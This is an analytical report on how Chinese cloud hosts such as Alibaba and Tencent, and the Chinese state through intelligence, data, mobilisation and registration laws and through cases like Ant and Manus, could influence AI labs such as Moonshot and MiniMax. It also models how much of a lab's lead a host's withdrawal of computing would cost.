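Alibaba's original stake in Moonshot, about 36%, could have mattered far more than its stake in MiniMax. Companies in China, and many offshore ones, need two-thirds of the votes to approve major decisions such as mergers. In mainland companies, this includes issuing new shares. An investor with more than a third of the votes can block these decisions alone. If Alibaba's shares had ordinary votes, it might at first have been able to stop Moonshot from raising money from anyone else. Later funding rounds have probably taken the stake below a third, so Alibaba may have lost this power. Private investors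 often have contractual vetoes too, but these normally end when a company lists.

It is also unclear how many votes Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, will have. MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company, but according to sources cited in The Straits Times, Moonshot has had to give up its offshore structure and become a mainland company to get regulators' approval for its listing. Mainland law allows shares with extra votes under some conditions, so Yang could still have them. If he doesn't, Alibaba might be one of Moonshot's largest voters, able to block major decisions if a few other investors joined it.

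Until the listing, then, Alibaba probably has more power over Moonshot than over MiniMax. With a veto, Alibaba could perhaps prevent a merger or a share sale, but the founder and his managers would still choose what to train and when to release it.

### The host also makes rival models

Alibaba and Tencent both train large language models, Qwen and Hunyuan, and sell access to them. Their cloud businesses therefore earn rent from labs that compete with those models for customers. At Alibaba, Zhou Jingren was chief technology officer of the cloud business and also led Tongyi, the lab that develops Qwen. He joined the Alibaba Partnership, the small group that steers the company, in October 2025, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026).

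The conflict can hurt the labs even if nobody at Alibaba is hostile to them. If Alibaba gets 10,000 new chips and both Moonshot and the Qwen team want them, it has to choose who gets them. An independent cloud company would probably rent to whichever customer paid more. Alibaba also has to consider what Qwen would lose by waiting, and the people arguing for Qwen work at Alibaba. This doesn't mean that Zhou ever took chips from a lab to give them to Qwen.

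The labs also depend on their hosts to sell their models. Alibaba's cloud offered Kimi K3 soon after its release, and Tencent's cloud has offered DeepSeek's R1. A platform that sells several models decides which to show first, which to recommend, and how cheaply to sell its own. It can also see which customers use a rival's model and how much, so Alibaba, for example, knows whom to contact when it has a better Qwen model to sell. This is a smaller danger to the labs than losing their training machines, because customers can usually buy the same model from the lab itself or from another cloud.

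The danger for MiniMax is mostly in the future, because Alibaba's purchases of its models made up only about 0.4% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. But MiniMax expects to develop industry-specific AI products with Alibaba. If that works, Alibaba will learn which customers want MiniMax's models and why, and could later offer those customers a similar product built on Qwen.

### What Alibaba would lose by harming a lab

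The usual reply to worries about investor-hosts is that an investor who harms a company lowers the value of its own shares. If Alibaba cut off Moonshot's computing and Moonshot lost half its valuation of about $50 billion, Alibaba would lose about $5 billion. This assumes that Alibaba owns 20% of Moonshot, which is a guess. If the same happened at MiniMax, Alibaba would lose about $420 million at the HK$165 issue price. Tencent, which has a much smaller stake, would lose less than $100 million from the same fall in MiniMax's value.

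Alibaba would lose little rental income by cutting off a lab it hosts. When chips are scarce, it could rent the lab's machines to another customer within days or give them to Qwen. Its shares in the lab and its reputation would discourage it, though the shares protect Moonshot much better than they protect MiniMax.

Whether $5 billion is enough to deter Alibaba from harming Moonshot depends on what Alibaba would gain, which nobody outside the company can calculate well. If Alibaba's managers thought that having the best Chinese model was worth $10 billion to its cloud business, and that only Moonshot stood in the way, the loss on the shares wouldn't stop them. But harming Moonshot would help Qwen only if no other rival took Moonshot's place, and DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax would all try to. Alibaba would bear the whole loss and share the benefit with its other competitors. This is a stronger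 reason to expect restraint than the shares alone, and it holds as long as several labs have models of similar quality.

The record so far fits the reply. Kimi overtook Qwen for a time while Alibaba was hosting Moonshot, and Alibaba has agreed to higher caps for MiniMax. In each case, though, Alibaba benefited, through rent, a rising share price or a customer for its new chips.

The protection also weakens as a lab sells new shares to others and Alibaba's percentage falls. The reply is also less convincing for harm that is hard to notice. If Alibaba gave Qwen first choice of every new chip shipment, Moonshot might grow a little more slowly, but its valuation might never visibly drop, and other cloud customers would have no reason to leave.

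## How the Chinese state can direct clouds and labs

Alibaba has commercial reasons not to harm Moonshot or MiniMax, but the Chinese government might want something from a lab that Alibaba doesn't. Officials could then give Alibaba an order or go directly to the lab. They can demand information by law, withhold approvals, and use party organisations and small shareholdings inside large companies. They can use most of these powers on a lab without its cloud provider's help.

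| Instrument | What it could give the state | Does it need the host? |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Files, interviews, entry to buildings | No, but a host could help without the lab knowing |
| Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law | Records, data and technical help; some power to suspend services | No, but the same applies |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law | Use of machines in an emergency | Yes, if the lab rents its machines |
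| Model registration | Test results; a say over public release | No |
| Party committee | Information and influence inside a company | No, if the lab has one |
| Golden share | A board seat and perhaps a veto | Not known in any lab or cloud unit |
| Control of listings, foreign investment and travel | Power over a lab's money, owners and staff | No |

### Intelligence agencies and the duty to help

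People outside China often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, amended in 2018, as proof that Chinese companies can't keep secrets from their government. Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen must support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and must keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require this help.

Other articles in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) are more specific:

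- Under Article 16, officers with the right documents may enter restricted places, question people, and read or take relevant files.
- Under Article 17, they may requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment there. They must return what they take and pay for its use.
- Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

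Officers who wanted to know about Moonshot's next model could question its engineers, who know far more about it than Alibaba does, but then someone at Moonshot would know the state was interested. If the officers instead asked Alibaba for usage records and copies of stored files, Article 7 would forbid Alibaba from telling Moonshot. This is the clearest way a host adds to the state's own power. How useful it is depends on whether Moonshot encrypts its files and keeps the key.

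The law covers intelligence gathering. Article 11 tells the agencies to collect intelligence on foreign-linked activities that endanger China's security, and Article 2 adds a second purpose, supporting major national decisions. An official could probably argue that collecting information on a leading AI lab serves that purpose. No article covers what a company should build or sell, so the law might let the state learn what a lab has, but it doesn't let the state direct the lab's research.

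Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, points out that the draft law listed companies, parties and public bodies, while the final text refers only to "organisations", which seems to leave nobody out. By her reading, the duty could also cover the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent. Chinese intelligence agencies could then reach a MiniMax model in an Alibaba data centre in Singapore through Alibaba. If the data centre belonged to a Malaysian company, they would have to go through MiniMax.

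How much a company could refuse is disputed. Tanner points out in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that the law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to help, so even a company that declined politely might risk punishment. Lawyers for Huawei argued in 2018 that the law did not oblige the company to put secret access into its products. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), thinks foreign readers have made too much of Article 7. He also thinks the wording is the wrong concern, because the security agencies face no independent check whatever the law requires. Carlsson similarly concludes that the duty to help comes from power relations and custom, and that the law only wrote down an existing practice.

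There is no public case of an agency using the law to get an AI lab's files from a cloud company. The absence of public cases is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because the law requires everyone involved to keep such requests secret.

### Police requests and the data laws

The Cybersecurity Law imposes a similar duty on companies that run computer networks. Under Article 30, "network operators" must give technical support to the police and state security agencies when those agencies are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. Older commentary calls this Article 28, its number before amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 added two articles ahead of it. One of the new articles, Article 20, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening the monitoring of AI risks.

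CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the amended text, defines network operators as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. This clearly includes Alibaba's cloud, and Moonshot when it runs Kimi for the public, so the police can approach either company. Article 23 requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, so a host should be able to show the police half a year of traffic to and from a lab's machines.

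The translation shows no penalty for a company that refuses to help under Article 30. Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law creates a closely related duty, requiring organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data after a strict approval procedure. Article 48 sets a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for refusing. That is a tiny sum for Alibaba, and its managers would worry more about being fined personally and about later trouble with regulators. Regulators can suspend a company's business or revoke its licence for serious breaches of other parts of the Cybersecurity Law, such as the rules on banned content.

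In 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a security review of the company. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, which stayed off them for about a year and a half. In 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) under the two data laws and a third one on personal information. It used the app stores to cut Didi off from new customers but otherwise dealt with Didi directly.

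An incident from December 2021 suggests that cloud companies don't tell the state everything they know. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool, and reported it to the US foundation that maintains it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of the flaw later from others and suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. The punishment was mild, but it gave cloud companies a reason to report flaws to the ministry sooner.

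### Requisition in an emergency

The National Defence Mobilisation Law covers wars and comparable threats. The standing committee of the national legislature can order a mobilisation if the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is in danger. Under Article 54 of the 2010 version, the state may then requisition civilian resources, including equipment and premises that organisations own or use, if its own reserves fall short. Article 55 obliges the organisations to hand them over. The legislature amended the law in August 2026, with effect from 1 October, so the article numbers may have changed.

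This law would reach a lab that rents its computers through the lab's cloud provider. If the state ordered Alibaba to hand over the data centre that houses Moonshot's cluster, Moonshot would lose the cluster and have no say. The state could use the machines for its own work or give them to another lab, but it would still need Moonshot's engineers to go on training Moonshot's model. There is no known case of a national mobilisation under this law, and using it to seize AI chips would show the world that the Chinese government considered itself in an emergency.

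### Registering a model before release

A lab must register a chatbot with the authorities before it opens the service to the Chinese public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require this of services that could influence public opinion. A technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests roughly as follows:

1. The lab collects at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as banned political content and discrimination.
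2. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
3. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and at most 5% of a set that it should.
4. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration checks the documents, tests the model itself and passes the file to Beijing.

The regulator can also inspect the service later. Under Article 19, the lab must then explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

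Registration applies only to the lab, and the big cloud companies have had no obvious advantage in getting approved. Zhipu and MiniMax were in the first group of companies approved, at the end of August 2023, about two weeks before Alibaba opened Qwen's chatbot to the public.

The state can use registration to delay a product or change how it answers. But the Measures exempt research and models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A lab wouldn't have to register its best model if it kept that model for its own researchers, so the state would have to learn about it in some other way.

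### Party committees and golden shares

The Communist Party also has its own organisations inside companies. Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions these organisations need to operate, and under the party's constitution any workplace with three or more full party members should have one. Alibaba and Tencent have had party committees for more than a decade. It is unclear which of the three labs have them.

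A party committee's powers depend on who owns the company. At state-owned companies such as China Mobile, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does, and the party chooses the top managers. At private companies, the committee's formal tasks are to promote party policy, see that the company obeys the law and lead the trade union. It has no vote on the board. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt found in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021) that only a small minority of private listed companies had written a role for the party into their charters.

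The state needs no special law to direct a state-owned cloud provider. If Zhipu moved its training to China Mobile's machines, the party could ask the managers it had appointed there to slow down a contract or report on Zhipu's work. To get the same from Alibaba, officials would have to persuade or threaten a company that has its own shareholders.

*Golden shares* are small state shareholdings, usually 1%, that come with special rights. The best-documented case is ByteDance. In 2021 a company with three state-linked owners, one of them a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1% of ByteDance's main mainland subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. In January 2023 a subsidiary of the same fund took 1% of an Alibaba media company in Guangzhou, and later that year a state-backed company took 1% of a Tencent media subsidiary. The contracts are not public.

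These subsidiaries handle video and other media, where the state's main interest is censorship. Nobody has reported a golden share in Alibaba's or Tencent's cloud business, or in Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. A director at an Alibaba video company would have no reason to see Moonshot's contract. State funds own ordinary stakes in the labs, and a private agreement attached to such a stake could make it work much like a golden share.

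### What happened to Ant and Alibaba

In the best-known example of its power over a private technology company, the Chinese state used regulation rather than ownership. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest listing in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. On 2 November the regulators summoned him and Ant's managers and published draft rules that would make Ant's lending business less profitable. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

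The market regulator then opened an investigation into Alibaba in December 2020 and fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) the following April for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Ant had to restructure under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and Ant paid a further fine of about 7 billion yuan that July.

Officials stopped Ant's listing within ten days of Jack Ma's speech, but took more than two years to change how the company worked and who controlled it. They used ordinary regulatory powers and had real grounds for using some of them, since Ant arranged a great many loans and carried little of the risk. Critics of the crackdown pointed out that regulators had tolerated this until Ma's speech.

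Labs are more exposed to this kind of pressure than Ant was. Ant made large profits and could operate without its listing, while the labs pay for much of their computing by selling shares. Chinese companies must file with the securities regulator before they list abroad or in Hong Kong, so the state could slow Moonshot's research by holding up its planned listing. It could do this without involving Alibaba, though Alibaba would lose money as a shareholder.

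### Steps against AI companies since 2025

Since 2025 the state has intervened more often in AI companies in particular, mostly to keep technology, staff and ownership in China.

The state began with travel, advising leading AI founders and researchers in 2025 to avoid the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported. By May 2026 government agencies required some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China has long had such rules for nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned companies. Officials chose the AI staff by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer.

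In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short holidays. Revised exit rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, had taken effect on 15 September. They allow officials to stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026). It is unclear how many families need approval, but the sources expected the list to grow.

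Travel restrictions give the state more power over an AI lab than over most companies, because much of a lab's value is its researchers' knowledge. A founder who wants to move the lab abroad has to get those researchers out of China first. Officials can also put pressure on a founder without acting against the company or asking its cloud provider for anything.

The state now also requires government approval before US investors can buy into major AI companies, and its directive names Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, according to a report cited in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. The US government restricts such investments too. A lab that loses American investors has to raise more from Chinese ones, including Alibaba, Tencent and the state funds. This probably strengthens the companies that both invest in labs and host them, whether or not Beijing intended it.

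In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was also checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to the US model Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). The regulator seems to have approached the two labs directly.

### Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves, shows how far the state will go to keep a company Chinese. The events were roughly these:

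1. The company launched its agent in March 2025. In May it raised $75 million in a round led by the US investor Benchmark.
2. It then closed its offices in China, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore.
3. In December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy Manus, for about $2 billion.
4. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce began to examine whether the deal broke rules on technology exports, foreign investment and national security. Two co-founders could not leave China during the investigation, the Financial Times reported.
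5. Before a May summit between the US and Chinese presidents, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, prohibited the foreign investment and told all parties to end the deal (Business Today's *China blocks Meta Manus deal amid rising scrutiny over AI tech transfers*).
6. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August Manus prepared to resume independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

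The legal basis is unclear because Manus had its headquarters in Singapore, as National Herald's *China moves to block Meta's takeover of AI startup Manus* points out. The planner's brief statement mentioned only national laws and regulations. The planner may have relied on the 2021 foreign investment review rules, which let officials order a buyer to undo a completed deal. Accounts also differ on how much of Manus was still in China. National Herald reports that the company had closed its Chinese offices, while IBTimes UK, citing the New York Times, reports that its development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought it. Meta complied, although it had insisted the purchase was legal.

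The state did not prevent Manus's move to Singapore or its sale to Meta, and it took about eight months from the announcement to make Meta give up the company. It put pressure on the founders, Meta and their businesses. No cloud company seems to have played any part.

The Manus case makes it very unlikely that Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax could be sold to a foreign company, and makes a move abroad much riskier for them. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said, "If you start in China, you stay in China." In 2020 China extended its technology export controls to some algorithms, and officials could perhaps use the controls to stop a lab from publishing its weights. They don't seem to have done so, and China's labs have published many of their best models.

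### When the state goes through suppliers

Chinese officials often act through suppliers. Cloud companies may not host a website in mainland China unless its owner has registered it with the authorities, so an unregistered site goes offline without the police having to visit its owner. In June 2021, the Sichuan provincial government told power companies to cut off 26 suspected bitcoin-mining projects within two days. Bitcoin mining, like AI training, needs thousands of chips running day and night, and the mining stopped almost immediately after the power was cut.

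Websites and mining operations were numerous and some of their owners were hard to find, so it was much easier to give orders to a few cloud and power companies. A leading AI lab is one company with a known address, a famous founder and perhaps a stock-market listing to protect. Officials who wanted it to stop a training run could tell the founder. They might still prefer to order the host to shut the machines down if they expected the founder to stall, or wanted to be certain that the machines were off. The Sichuan case suggests that the host would obey and that the shutdown would take days.

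### Does ownership matter?

*Beyond Ownership* (2015), by Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, argues that ownership reveals little about a large Chinese company's independence from the state. Large private companies get subsidies, protected markets and political connections much as state-owned ones do, and they help carry out government policy in return. The paper found that the founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private companies had belonged to party or state bodies, such as legislatures and advisory assemblies. If this is right, the state's ability to direct Moonshot depends little on whether the lab rents computing from Alibaba, rents it from state-owned China Mobile or runs its own.

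The Ant and Manus cases support Milhaupt and Zheng's argument. The state did not need shares in either company, and Manus had even left the country. But Milhaupt and Zheng wrote about companies that had grown large by staying close to the state. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad and has sought less government money than Zhipu, so its ties to the state may be weaker. It could also have less protection when officials turn against it.

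The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes a less orderly state in *High Wire* (2024). In her account, top leaders want both growth and control, and usually leave technology companies alone. Agencies below them hesitate to act until the leaders show concern, then compete to look tough, and the crackdown goes further than anyone planned. When it hurts the economy, the leaders change course. Alibaba's history fits this pattern well. Regulators left it alone for years, punished it severely from 2020, and softened from 2022. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a public meeting with business leaders.

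Zhang applied a similar argument to AI in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She thinks China's AI rules offer the public little protection and serve mainly to show the industry that the government wants it to grow. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), found a cycle in the rules since 2017, in which the leadership tightened control when it felt confident about China's technology and economy and loosened it when China seemed to be behind. The travel limits of 2026 fit this pattern, since they came after a run of strong Chinese models.

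The labs' own dealings with the state give Zhang's view some support, because they suggest that the state lacks complete command of the labs and has to bargain with them. DeepSeek reportedly went back to training on Nvidia chips although officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's. State investors accepted non-voting shares in DeepSeek. Moonshot reportedly looked for Nvidia chips in several other countries while the government was telling state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips.

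The two views conflict less than they seem to. Zhang describes when the Chinese state acts and how clumsily, but she doesn't claim that a company could hold out once the top leaders had decided against it. The cases so far, which include a listing, a sale, an app and many people's travel, suggest that these leaders can stop almost anything a Chinese company does. There is much less evidence that they can make a lab do something difficult, such as train a better model or use chips that don't work well.

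## Whether the host would command a lab that pulled ahead

Alibaba could slow Moonshot down, and China's leaders could stop almost any lab outright. These powers would matter most if one lab got far ahead of its rivals, and writers on Chinese AI hold or imply four different views of who would then be in charge:

- Nobody would command the lab, because it buys from several suppliers and publishes its weights.
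- The conglomerate that hosts the lab would command it through its cloud.
- The state would command the lab through the host.
- The state would go straight to the lab and wouldn't need the host.

No Chinese lab has had a takeoff lead, so nobody can check these views directly. But each view implies things that outsiders might be able to observe.

### How far behind Chinese labs are

By most estimates, the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested V4 Pro on a range of skills in April and put it about eight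 months behind. Barry's note for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

The AISI and Epoch figures cover only hacking, which may be a weak point for Chinese labs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the two governments' institutes, gives no gap in months. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but in 41 attempts to exploit security holes it never ran its own code on the target. The best US models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

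Other measures give a narrower gap. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the top Chinese model was 3% behind the top American one on the LiveBench test, down from about 9% in May, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. A difference in scores can't be converted into months, though, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for the leading US model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months.

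Any lead a Chinese lab gains in the near future would be over other Chinese labs, and those leads seem to last a few months at most. Moonshot's K3 was the strongest Chinese model when it came out in July 2026. Newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have since overtaken it, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, though Moonshot then regained the top place among open-weight models with K3.1 Pro.

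### What a host's withdrawal would cost

A simple formula can illustrate, though not estimate, how much of its lead a lab could lose if it lost its host. Suppose that a lab's research speed is proportional to its computing power raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, halving the computing power halves the speed. If *a* is 0.5, the lab needs four times as much computing power to work twice as fast.

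Suppose a host supplies a share *s* of the lab's research computing and then withdraws it, and the lab takes *m* months to find a replacement.

1. The lab keeps 1 − *s* of its computing, so its speed falls to (1 − *s*)^*a* of normal.
2. In *m* months it does *m* × (1 − *s*)^*a* months' worth of normal work.
3. A rival that works at the lab's old pace does *m* months' worth in the same time. The lab therefore loses *m* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*a*) months of its lead.

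If *a* = 0.5 and the host withdraws computing for six months, a lab that loses 30% of its computing works at 84% of its normal speed and loses about one month of its lead. A lab that loses 80% works at 45% of normal speed and loses about 3.3 months. The table gives the lead lost in six months for other values of *a*.

| Share withdrawn | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
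| 30% | 0.6 months | 1.0 months | 1.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 80% | 2.3 months | 3.3 months | 4.1 months | 4.8 months |

MiniMax's accounts suggest that Alibaba supplies between a fifth and a third or so of its computing. At *a* = 0.5, losing that supply for six months would set MiniMax back roughly 0.6 to 1.2 months. It could reduce the delay further by moving chips from serving to research, but it would then have to turn customers away.

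A one-month loss would be small compared with the gap between Chinese and American labs. A 3.3-month loss would widen a six-month gap to more than nine months and would probably eliminate a lead over other Chinese labs. The host's share matters far more than the exact value of *a*. In the table, a lab loses more time when the host's share rises from 30% to 80% than when *a* rises from its lowest value to its highest at a 30% share.

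### What is known about *a*

Economists have tried to measure how much AI research depends on computing, without a clear result. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers can make up for missing chips. In one version of their model, researchers can do so fairly easily, and *a* would be small. In the other, which allows for the growing size of experiments on the best models, they can't, and a lab that lost most of its chips would slow down almost in proportion. Data on four companies aren't enough to show which version is right.

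The Chinese labs' record seems at first to show that *a* is small, because AISI found that their gap with American labs had narrowed. If *a* were 0.5, a lab with a tenth of an American rival's computing would work at about a third of the rival's speed and fall another eight months behind every year. A tenth is generous, since MiniMax's whole research budget in 2025 was less than 2% of what OpenAI spent on computing services.

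But Chinese labs have also learned from American models, and copying needs much less computing than discovery. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people who say stronger safeguards against distillation have since slowed both Moonshot and Zhipu. If the gap widens quickly in 2027, copying may have hidden how much the labs' shortage of chips was holding them back. That will be hard to tell, because the labs are also losing access to foreign chips.

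A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and that the capacity available in China couldn't make up the shortfall. A 12-month gap would mean working at half speed. With *a* = 0.5, a lab would have to lose 75% of its computing to slow down that much. If only half of Moonshot's computing is overseas, *a* would have to be 1. Moonshot hasn't published what share of its computing is overseas, so *a* can't be calculated from the forecast. The time between releases is also only a rough measure of research speed.

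Zhipu's recent work suggests that better model design can replace some computing power. Its next large model, GLM-5.5, has about 3 trillion parameters and missed its planned November release. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If outside tests confirm this, a lab short of chips can keep improving its models for a while, though it may not be able to repeat the gain on the same model.

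### Published weights and spare suppliers

Cheng points out that rivals can often reproduce part of a capability once one company has demonstrated it. By this argument, nobody commands a lab, because a lab whose lead lasts only weeks has little that a host would want to control. Publishing the weights further weakens the host's control, because customers can then use the model without the lab's own service.

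Moonshot sold K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 until it published the weights on 27 July. The period in which only Moonshot and its hosts could have had a copy of the finished model therefore lasted at most a few weeks or months. The weights are a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model. At $2 per chip-hour, 64 chips would cost about $1.1 million a year, which many companies could afford.

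The K3 licence is stricter than the one for Moonshot's earlier K2. Under the K2 licence, a company with a very popular product had to display the name "Kimi K2" but could otherwise use the model freely. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earned more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. Companies that use K3 internally, or build it into a feature of another product, don't need one. Almost every cloud platform that resells models is over the limit, according to the newsletter Interconnected.

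Moonshot has some bargaining power because Alibaba needs its agreement to sell K3 to cloud customers. Moonshot could in principle refuse or ask for a larger share of the revenue. Sacra reports that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But Alibaba's revenue from K3 is presumably tiny compared with its total sales, and Moonshot needs Alibaba's chips far more than Alibaba needs K3. The licence also doesn't stop Alibaba's engineers from running K3 internally.

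A lab can also get around its host through companies that specialise in serving other people's models. Two American companies, Fireworks AI and Together AI, serve Kimi models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. If Alibaba stopped serving Kimi, foreign customers would be barely affected. Those customers matter a lot to Moonshot, since more than 70% of its new users after K3's release came from outside China.

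SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up, is the best-known company of this kind in China. It sells access to many labs' open-weight models, usually without owning the models or the chips, but it has ties to the large cloud companies. In February 2025 it launched its DeepSeek service with Huawei's cloud, on Ascend chips, and that June Alibaba's cloud business led a funding round for it. A Chinese lab that turned to SiliconFlow to escape one conglomerate could end up on another's machines, or depend on a company that has Alibaba as a shareholder.

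None of these companies can replace a training cluster. Published weights protect a lab's customers and some of its income, but training its next model still takes thousands of chips that work together. For training, a lab's best protection is to have several suppliers, as MiniMax does. This works if one supplier withdraws for its own reasons, but much less well if they all withdraw for the same reason, as foreign hosts may do when the grace period for US licences ends on 17 February 2027.

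The idea that nobody commands the labs would look wrong if a lab with several suppliers lost one and then missed a release or gave up a project, or if a leading lab stopped publishing its weights and kept its lead for a year. Neither has happened so far, but labs have reasons to stop publishing their weights.

### What a real lead would change

A lab publishes its weights partly because it is behind. Free models attract developers and put pressure on the prices of closed ones, and a lab that is behind loses little by letting others study its work. If a lab with a takeoff lead published its weights, it would give rivals a tool that speeds up their research. The leading American labs keep their best models closed, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max. Danger is another reason to hold a model back, as when MiniMax decided to give M4's "Cyber" edition only to selected security institutions.

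A lab's host becomes more important when the lab stops publishing its weights. The finished weights then exist only on machines that the lab owns or rents, and they stay valuable for as long as the lab's lead lasts instead of for a few weeks. Customers also can't use the model through Fireworks or SiliconFlow.

The lab would also lose more if the host withdrew. In the formula above, chips are used only for experiments, and the researchers are people who would remain without the chips. If AI systems do most of the research, they run on chips too, so losing chips means losing researchers as well as experiments. The speed of research then falls roughly in proportion to computing, as if *a* were 1.

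If a lab's AI systems let it work twice as fast as its rivals, it does 12 months of ordinary research in six months, and its lead grows by six months. If a host that supplies 80% of its chips withdraws them, the lab does only 2.4 months' worth in the same time while its rivals do six, so its lead shrinks by 3.6 months. The withdrawal leaves its lead 9.6 months smaller than it would have been. This is again an illustration, and it leaves out how slower research also delays the better models that would have sped up later work. But it suggests that a threat to withdraw chips would be much more frightening in a takeoff than it is now.

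It is less certain that such a lab would need one very large cluster. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects limits on remote computing to hit the large pre-training runs behind flagship models hardest. These runs need chips in one place. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's rose from about 5% to 55%. Much of post-training consists of the model attempting tasks, and a lab can spread that work over many sites.

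If Chinese labs follow the same path, a lab in a takeoff could divide its work among several hosts. MiniMax doesn't seem to have gone that far yet, since reinforcement learning for M4 used only a fifth as much computing as pre-training. Only a few Chinese companies could also supply as many chips as a leading lab would want, wherever the chips were. Alibaba would probably be one of them, and few of the others would have 20,000 chips to spare.

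### Would Alibaba command Moonshot?

Sacra comes close to saying that a conglomerate controls the labs it hosts through its cloud. It points out that Moonshot's cloud partners control access to customers and offer competing models, and that Alibaba backs Moonshot even though its own Qwen competes with Moonshot's Kimi. The best argument for this view is that a host can quietly ration chips while they are scarce.

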